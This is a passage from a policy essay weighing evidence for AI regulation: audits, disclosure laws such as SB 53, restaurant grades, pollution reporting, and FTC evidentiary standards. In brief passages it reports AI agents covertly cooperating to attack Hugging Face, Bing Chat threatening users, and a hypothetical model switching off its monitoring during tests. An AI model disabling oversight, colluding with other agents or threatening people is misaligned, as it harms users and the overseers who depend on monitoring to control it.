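Other parts of the Gujarat system don't carry over as well. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures misalignment, and two honest auditors may disagree. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants than with about five frontier developers and a handful of qualified auditors. The researchers introduced the features together, so we can't be sure how much each contributed, and a law that adopted only the cheapest might achieve much less.

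American financial audits have a longer record but provide a less controlled test. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting by auditors, required the lead partners on an audit to rotate every five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act gave the power to hire and fire them to independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts are being examined.

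Inspection seems to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US that the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to allow it. The auditors who could face inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

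Inspection hasn't made audits reliable, though. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits examined. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but the rate was still that high more than twenty years after the reform. Auditors have also cheated on inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its senior staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. AI regulators should expect similar cheating if developers or auditors can find out in advance which tests a second team will repeat.

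Accountants also have advantages that AI auditors lack. They share detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt, and they can ask a company's bank to confirm how much money is in its account. An AI auditor could ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer had rented, but for most questions about how a model behaved in internal tests, the only records are the developer's own.

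## Whether disclosure rules change what companies do

For a disclosure rule to change a company's conduct, the company has to publish the information, someone has to understand it, that person has to act on it, and the company has to respond. If each step had a 70 percent chance of happening and the steps were independent, all four would happen only 24 percent of the time. A company can also skip some of these steps by fixing an embarrassing fault before it has to disclose it.

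Suppose a 100-page system card mentions on page 70 that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 2,000 test runs. The developer could have left this out, since SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. A reader who finds it has to work out whether 3 in 2,000 is a lot, which depends on the test conditions and how the previous model did on the same test. A subscriber who works that out may have no safer chatbot to switch to. If enough customers complain, the developer can fix the model, but it can also change the test or describe the behavior in more reassuring terms next time.

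Very few subscribers will get to page 70 anyway. The realistic readers are people whose jobs give them a reason to look.

| Reader | What this reader can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents, sue or, in the EU, order a model off the market | Too few staff who understand the tests |
| Journalist | Embarrass the company and alert officials | Technical findings rarely make a good story |
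| Business buyer | Choose another developer or negotiate contract terms | Developers test and report in different ways |
| Insurer | Charge more or refuse coverage | Too few past losses to set a price |
| Rival lab | Look for the same fault in its own models | Little reason to publicize a fault it shares |

The best example so far of an AI disclosure changing a company's conduct is OpenAI's post about the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic, a rival lab, to search its own test records. No law required the post. It had this effect because Anthropic's staff understood it immediately, had similar records to search and could fix what they found.

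### Restaurant hygiene grades

One example can't show how often disclosure works, but other industries have a much longer record. A well-known case is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. Then a local television station used hidden cameras to film dirty kitchens. In January 1998, two months after the broadcast, the county introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows.

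Hygiene grade cards seemed to change how both restaurants and their customers behaved. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), which followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B.

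Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions, because higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become more generous. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to admissions in the rest of California and admissions for other digestive disorders. This became one of the most influential findings in favor of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading afterwards, and officials or commentators cited the result in 61 percent of the debates that later researchers identified.

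While designing a randomized trial of restaurant hygiene grading near Seattle, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noticed that hospital admissions varied so much that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. They wondered why an effect that size had been easy to detect in Los Angeles, so they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019).

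The longer record showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading policies, and found the same "effect". When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect of grading disappeared.

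In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline was large compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is the simpler explanation because the cards can't explain why admissions began to fall about four years before the first one went up.

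Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades may well have changed where people ate and the scores inspectors recorded. But there is little credible evidence that the grades reduced hospitalizations. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by treating better scores as proof of safer models.

Grades also depend on the people who assign them. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, these include grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

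Putting information where customers will see it does seem to help. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with Yelp and the city of San Francisco that displayed hygiene scores on Yelp's restaurant pages. Customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to others. When Yelp added a plain warning for the worst restaurants, purchase intention fell by another 9 percent, and the warned restaurants became less likely to earn a second warning. The drop in repeat warnings is the closest of these results to a change in conduct, although it too relies on inspectors' scores.

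### The Toxics Release Inventory

Factory pollution is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because the people in danger are often not the customers. After the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to disclose their toxic emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that Congress wanted to inform neighbors, consumers and activists, who would then pressure polluters.

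Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency called the program one of the country's most "common-sense, cost-effective tools". But nobody had tracked these emissions before the law, so there was no earlier trend to compare with the decline.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, linked oil refineries' toxic reports to census data on each plant to look for causes other than disclosure. Refineries had become much cleaner, but mostly as a byproduct of ordinary regulation of other pollutants, since equipment that captures one kind of pollution often captures another. Earlier studies had found that the worst polluters' share prices dropped when the reports came out, but they treated each company's drop as independent even though all the reports came out on the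 same day. After Bui corrected this error, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant.

Bui concluded that if disclosure did make refineries cleaner, it most likely did so through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate. Refineries in states with their own targets for cutting toxic emissions polluted significantly less for their size. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found something similar across states. Health risks fell significantly where states processed the data, but hardly changed where states merely passed it on to the public, even though factories there released fewer pounds of chemicals.

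A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a factory can lower the total pounds it reports without making anyone much safer. An AI developer could similarly reduce its count of minor policy violations while leaving a rare but catastrophic fault unfixed.

Journalists publicized pollution data less than Congress might have hoped. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a search of local newspapers for stories on each state's 20 biggest polluters when the yearly data came out. Only 4 percent of those polluters got any coverage. This problem should be milder for AI because frontier developers are much more famous than the average chemical plant, but reporters still have to find the important parts of what companies disclose.

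Neighbors do sometimes react to disclosure. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that house prices in affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent when power plants and other industries joined the inventory in 1998. An earlier study of Massachusetts, co-written by Bui, found no significant effect on prices. Perhaps buyers respond to a large surprise but not to routine updates. Either way, lower house prices nearby give a factory little reason to pollute less.

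The data was also poor. Companies reported their own emissions, the government checked about 50 plants, and some companies reported totals smaller than the sum of their component figures. SB 53 relies on self-reporting too.

Companies may also shift harmful activity to places a disclosure rule doesn't cover. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes a study of power companies under the federal greenhouse gas reporting program, which covers plants that emit more than 25,000 tons. Companies with plants on both sides of the threshold lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their smaller plants rose by 25 to 60 percent. A developer that had to report only on models for sale would have a similar reason to run its riskiest experiments on internal models, so SB 53's coverage of internal use matters.

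### The argument that mandated disclosure usually fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent forms, contracts and much else, and concluded that compulsory disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They argue that too many things have to go right: lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and people must want to read them, understand them and know how to use them. They also argue that most people facing a hard decision would rather have advice.

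They also describe how disclosure requirements accumulate. Lawmakers add another item after each new scandal, until a form that was once short enough to read becomes too long. Each addition seems reasonable at the time because it answers a real complaint.

The most worrying criticism of disclosure rules for AI policy is that they displace better ones, because legislators can pass them easily and then feel they have dealt with the problem. California's legislature dropped audits from SB 53 and kept the reporting requirements, which fits this account. But the governor had already vetoed a bill with audits, so the realistic alternative may have been no law.

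Ben-Shahar and Schneider conceded that very simple information can work, and gave the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene cards as their example. The later reanalysis weakens that example, so their case against mandated disclosure is somewhat stronger than they thought.

In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb accepts much of the criticism but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. Some disclosures, such as blunt warnings, are meant to influence people without teaching them anything, so the argument about overloaded readers doesn't apply to them. Bubb would test each kind and keep the ones that work. Another reviewer, in The Regulatory Review, points to financial reports, which markets, private plaintiffs and the government all use, and adds that having to report can make a company examine itself. The reviewer also asks what is so wrong with greenhouse gas reporting, though the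 power companies' smaller plants are one problem with it.

In *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider asked their critics to tell lawmakers that mandated disclosure is "no longer a respectable panacea". This claim is weaker than saying disclosure never works, and most of the critics could probably agree with it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about inexperienced people facing an unfamiliar choice, so it applies quite well to the training-data notices under California's AB 2013, which address the general public. It applies much less to an incident report sent to a government office, or to a system card read by another lab's safety team. Those readers do this work regularly, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves say that people become expert at decisions they make often.

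### Before and after the AI laws

No good study yet shows whether SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice has made any developer behave more safely. Both are new and cover only a few companies, most of which came under them at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Some evidence exists on whether the documents companies publish have improved.

The best evidence concerns safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, it checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

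Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, but readers relying on those accounts would have missed 64 percent of the material changes. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general subject of a change counts as disclosing it. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were less open about these changes, leaving 70 percent of them unidentified, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

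Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The share of unidentified changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect, and 67 percent in the five after. Zhu makes no causal claim, and the comparison is weak because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's share rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

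Zhu's measurements also have limits. Language models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had properly announced them. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the share that went unannounced.

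The law may require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms ("we made our safeguards more flexible") without listing the promises it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes a list of changes, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

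For model reports, the low scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* can serve only as a baseline for judging SB 53, because the index came out just before the law took effect. Xiong and colleagues note that 14 companies prepared reports for the index's 2024 edition and that some disclosed new information in them. This suggests that a standard form and a public ranking can get companies to publish more without a law, but scores were lower a year later, so the effect may not last.

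Incident reports are even harder to compare, because California's first public summary isn't due until 2027. An increase in reported incidents would also be hard to interpret, because models might be behaving worse or companies might be looking harder for problems.

SB 53 could inform later policy even if no developer changed its safeguards this year. It could also, as Ziosi and colleagues note, help government bodies verify what companies say. But officials would have to analyze the reports, and the experience with toxic emissions suggests that funding should go to that analysis.

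### What disclosure costs

There doesn't seem to be a good official or academic estimate of what SB 53 or the EU code costs a frontier developer. For a rough calculation, suppose compliance takes ten full-time employees who cost $400,000 each. The total of $4 million is 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer that just reaches SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.02 percent for one with $20 billion. The smaller developer can afford this, though its burden relative to revenue is 40 times as large. The same fixed cost would take 80 percent of revenue at a startup with $5 million.

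SB 53 largely avoids overburdening smaller developers by asking much less of them. AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, so a tiny company that builds its own model has to cover the same twelve topics as OpenAI. In practice, it can do so with a page or two of generalities, which takes little work but isn't very informative. If the state insisted on useful detail, it would need to exempt small companies or give them a simpler form.

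Disclosure rules also cost the government money. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grading, which raised its food safety budget by roughly 19 percent. A state office that reads frontier developers' reports would deal with fewer companies but need more expensive experts.

Public disclosure can also help attackers, for example by revealing which jailbreaks still work. A company can give regulators such details in confidence, but someone outside the company should check that it isn't citing security to hide something merely embarrassing.

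A subtler drawback of disclosure rules is box-ticking. Safety researchers who spend a month filling in a report have a month less to test the model. If the law rewards complete paperwork, sensible managers will hire people who are good at producing it. The AB 2013 notices from OpenAI and Inflection, for example, have an entry for each topic but hardly any facts.

### Designs that the evidence favors

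The studies suggest that disclosures work best when they are short, use the same format for every company and reach somebody who can act on them. A standard format may matter even more than making disclosure compulsory. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores in Los Angeles improved almost as much at restaurants that could choose whether to display their cards as at those that had to, though the restaurants with a choice may have expected to lose it.

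Copying the letter grades would be a mistake, since there is no agreed standard for an A in AI safety and examiners could inflate the grades. A better option would be a one-page factual form, which could state whether the developer tested the version it released, how many serious incidents it found and how long each went unnoticed, how often its monitors caught known misbehavior, and which safety commitments it had weakened since the last form. A hospital choosing between two models could compare the forms in ten minutes. The long system card would still be worth publishing for rival labs and researchers, who can use the detail.

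Much less evidence supports long reports for the general public, or summaries so broad that every company can write the same one. California's anonymized incident summaries won't help a buyer avoid a careless developer either. The state could name the company, as health inspectors name restaurants, and still keep technical details confidential.

Regulators also need staff who can make the reports usable. New York's new AI office could begin with a standard incident form. Developers would probably welcome one, since they have 72 hours to report an incident.

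## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

Legislators disagree about how much they need to know before passing a rule for AI, and especially about whether somebody has to get hurt before the government imposes binding rules. They can't study a rule for 21 years before passing it, which is how long researchers took to show there was little evidence that Los Angeles County's restaurant grades kept people out of the hospital.

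### The case for waiting

Serious skeptics of early regulation, who don't usually claim that AI is harmless, argue that a regulator who hasn't seen a harm will probably design a bad rule against it. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing law alone until "we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine or ordinary software. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the same instructions are in the public library.

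The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities people assign to an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price fire coverage because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check a forecast against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these skeptics in order to disagree with them.

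Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, applies similar reasoning to chatbot harms to children, which people are already suing over. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says many of them copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools.

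SB 53 gives some support to the skeptics' case for waiting. Its drafters had to guess what a critical safety incident would look like, and the law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Legislators would probably have written a better definition if they had waited a year.

### The case for seeking evidence by law

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting won't necessarily produce the evidence, because companies control much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that caused it, so other developers couldn't learn much from the episode.

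Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A developer that follows this advice will have fewer incriminating documents but will know less about its own product. If the law requires every developer to record the risks it finds, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so.

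A good record can also be misleading when the harm is rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers too confident. A system with a 5 percent chance of disaster on each use will get through nine uses safely about 63 percent of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or assess its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the uncertainty. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of frontier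 models, records of computing use, documented shutdown procedures and a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'.

The paper slightly understates the cost of process rules. It calls the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems right, but its list also includes independent risk assessments. A process rule that requires a six-month assessment before release would delay a model as much as a substantive rule would.

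### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Both sides claim to support "evidence-based" policy, so part of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues for including simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI, though, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will get out of control.

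The report describes historical cases in which companies publicly questioned what their own research had found. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public the companies kept calling for more studies. Cigarette packs did not carry a federal warning until 1966, and it was a single cautious line. Energy companies behaved similarly over climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to the report, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

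These examples support compulsory disclosure better than they support strict limits on AI. The tobacco companies had the evidence and hid it, so a law that forced them to publish their research could have saved many lives. But AI developers may not know how likely a catastrophe is. The report also says it isn't accusing AI companies of the same motives, and people who ask for more evidence may be sincere.

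The early internet is a better comparison for people who worry about acting too late. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program intended to count the machines online, and it disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By then, the basic design was hard to change. But a regulator in 1975 might well have locked in a worse design, so this case doesn't clearly show that early rules are better.

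The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They also complain that five of the seventeen didn't disclose their ties to industry. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, then became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which Casper and colleagues also want. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

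The evidence available to a regulator varies a lot between risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future abilities, it has to rely more on laboratory studies, modeling and theory. It concludes that AI systems at the time weren't capable enough to escape human control permanently.

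The evidence changed within months, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control of them, so the hack wasn't the lasting loss of control that the safety report describes, but part of the concern was no longer confined to the laboratory. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

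### A test for whether a rule is worth having

A simple formula helps to explain why some rules need more evidence than others. A rule is worth having if

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance of the harm in a given year without the rule, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the rule prevents, and C is the rule's full yearly cost, including delays and lost benefits as well as paperwork.

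The numbers below are hypothetical. The disclosure rule costs each of five developers $4 million and the government $10 million. Most of the cost of requiring approval before release comes from useful models reaching customers late.

| | Disclosure rule | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the harm (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Size of the harm (H) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share the rule prevents (r) | 5% | 40% |
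| Expected benefit (p × H × r) | $50 million | $400 million |
| Full cost (C) | $30 million | $2 billion |
| Net result | $20 million gain | $1.6 billion loss |
| Value of p at which the rule breaks even | 0.6% | 5% |

In this example, approval prevents eight times as much harm as disclosure but costs 67 times as much. Approval is justified only if the yearly risk is above 5 percent, while disclosure is justified if the risk is above 0.6 percent. Supporters of disclosure can therefore make their case with weaker evidence, such as a few worrying tests and a near miss.

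Supporters of approval could also make their case by making the process cheaper. If officials decided quickly enough to cut the yearly cost to $300 million, approval would pass the test even at a 1 percent risk. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would have different values of C because only the MONITOR Act makes every advanced model wait.

Even a low-cost disclosure rule has to prevent enough harm to justify it. If the rule prevented 0.5 percent of the harm instead of 5 percent, it would break even only at a risk of 6 percent, which is higher than the break-even risk for approval. Disclosure has a mixed record in other industries, so the rule's supporters still need evidence about r, the share of harm it would prevent.

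Another argument for disclosure is that it can improve later decisions. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is only 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 9 percent. The average is still about 1 percent, so a legislator who knows nothing more should reject a rule requiring approval before release. If disclosure revealed that the risk was 9 percent, requiring approval would produce a net gain of $1.6 billion a year. A 10 percent chance of learning this is worth $160 million a year, more than five times what the disclosure rule costs. Even if the reports would reveal a high risk only one time in five, the information would be worth $32 million a year, just enough to cover the rule's cost. This assumes that the legislature acts on what it learns and that the reports don't raise false alarms.

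### Where the test fails

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no past record to calculate it from. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent a year, both rules in the table fail at the bottom of the range and pass at the top. People can still use the formula to work out what they would have to believe to support a rule. For example, somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently support approval on these figures.

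The value of r may be nearly as uncertain. Approval prevents harm only if the regulator's tests can identify dangerous models. In a study described in the safety report, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. A regulator relying on those benchmarks would have approved them. A rule could even have a negative r if it drove customers to less careful developers abroad.

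The test also gives strange results when H is enormous. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts the death of everyone on Earth at roughly $100 quadrillion. At that value, approval before release would be worth $2 billion a year if it cut a one in 20 million yearly risk of extinction by 40 percent. Nobody can tell a risk of one in 20 million from one in 20 billion, so the answer would depend on whose guess the government used. Ignoring extinction because it is hard to price would be absurd, but letting any imaginable catastrophe justify any rule would be nearly as bad. A better approach is to ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, with some evidence for each step that researchers can test.

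Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A million users may each gain a little from a chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide, but most people don't think the users' convenience makes up for the death. Rights also limit regulators. A court that finds a disclosure law unconstitutional won't uphold it even if its benefits exceed its costs.

### What the law requires of the FTC

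The FTC follows legal thresholds, not this formula, when deciding when to act. The thresholds depend on the action it wants to take and rise as the consequences for companies become more serious.

A regulator needs very little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being violated, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not." If a company refuses to answer a civil investigative demand, like those OpenAI and Anthropic received in October, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court will generally do so if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant.

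To file a complaint, FTC commissioners must vote that they have "reason to believe" a company is violating or has violated the law, and that a case would be in the public interest. This requires much less evidence than the agency will later need to prove its allegations. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that Standard Oil of California couldn't challenge the FTC's "reason to believe" in court while the agency's case against it was in progress. The FTC doesn't have to wait for an injury, since likely deception or likely harm is enough.

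Before proposing an industry-wide rule against a deceptive or unfair practice, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It can rely on orders it has already issued against companies for that practice, or on other information that indicates a "widespread pattern". It must also publish an early notice, analyze the costs and benefits, and give interested people a chance to ask for a hearing. A court can strike down the rule if substantial evidence doesn't support it.

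The FTC met this standard for its rule against fake reviews, which it began work on in November 2022 and issued in August 2024. Such a rule lets the agency seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks it, even for a first offense. A rule against AI washing looks feasible because the FTC could cite its thirteen cases.

A rule about frontier developers' safety claims would be harder to justify, because none of those cases involved a frontier developer and it is unclear what a "widespread pattern" would mean in an industry with about five companies. Requiring a widespread pattern is even less suitable for catastrophes. The requirement protects businesses from rules based on one unusual case, which is sensible for misleading advertisements, but a disaster that might happen only once would never meet it.

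Legislatures don't have to meet this standard. When a law regulates business without restricting a fundamental right, federal courts usually ask only whether it has a conceivable rational basis. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require approval before a model's release without first proving that any model had hurt anyone, although courts would examine rules about speech more closely. Politicians who say they can't act without evidence of harm are usually stating a view about good policy, not a legal requirement.

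### How regulators obtain evidence

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, what they tell parents and how they enforce age limits.

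Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that he didn't want to "learn about the market through enforcement." He said the study would help legislators, who have mostly had to rely on anecdotes and a few famous cases. He also expects it to show what consumers think chatbots can do, which would help the agency decide whether the companies' claims are false.

The drawback of a 6(b) study is that it usually takes about five years, according to Ferguson. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also warned that one can take years to reach the public. The FTC chose only a few companies this time so that it could move faster, and Ferguson expects a report in 2027. Even so, OpenAI has introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers since the orders went out, so parts of the report will describe products that have changed. By June, according to MLex, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions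 on companion chatbots.

These studies can go faster. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, to describe their AI partnerships within 45 days. The FTC (2025) published a staff report about a year later. A similar study of frontier developers' safety tests would need to cover only about five companies, so it would not need the White House approval that federal paperwork law generally requires before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more. The FTC could repeat the questions every year to find out whether the risks were changing.

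Incident databases are better at revealing new kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are. They contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and they seldom show how many people used the product safely. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 briefing from Congress's auditors, says nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That is roughly 8 million people. Comparing these figures doesn't show how dangerous chatbots are, because most families who suffer a loss never sue and some troubled young people would have died anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, or measure how often chatbots gave dangerous advice to users in crisis.

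The 20 cases can still justify an investigation, and perhaps a targeted safeguard. If a chatbot tells a suicidal child how to die, a regulator can know that something is wrong without a national death rate. Banning teenagers from using chatbots would require much better evidence, because a ban would also affect the millions who weren't harmed.

Whistleblowers can tell regulators what to look for. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, supported the chatbot study partly because of reports that employees might have warned their companies that they weren't doing enough to protect young users. An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, but a specific tip is easy to check. If a researcher says that managers rejected a safety test in March, an agency can demand the March emails. Without the tip, the agency might make a general request and receive 50,000 irrelevant pages.

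A whistleblower's tip can be enough to start an investigation, while a rule for the whole industry needs evidence from more than one company. The evidence should also fit the rule's purpose. A terrible incident shows that a danger exists, but it doesn't show that a licensing office would have caught it. Legislators could make the debate more productive by saying in advance which findings would change their minds. This table lists such findings for the main proposals.

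| Kind of rule | Finding that would justify it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing-claim rule | Surveys show that customers read a common safety claim as promising more than developers can prove | Customers already understand the claim correctly, or developers respond by withholding useful safety information |
| Disclosure of risks | Developers know about serious dangers or incidents that they haven't published, and regulators, buyers or rivals act on such reports | After several years, the reports have told these readers nothing new and changed no decisions |
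| Disclosure of training | Specific facts about training help outsiders find serious faults or lead buyers to choose differently | Summaries vague enough to protect trade secrets are too vague for anyone to use |
| Compulsory audits | Auditors with inside access often find important errors in developers' own safety reports | Repeat checks show that auditors miss the same faults as developers, or approve whatever their clients say |
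| Approval before release | Tests can identify models likely to cause severe harm, and developers release such models anyway | Tests can't separate dangerous models from safe ones, or equally dangerous models are already free to download |
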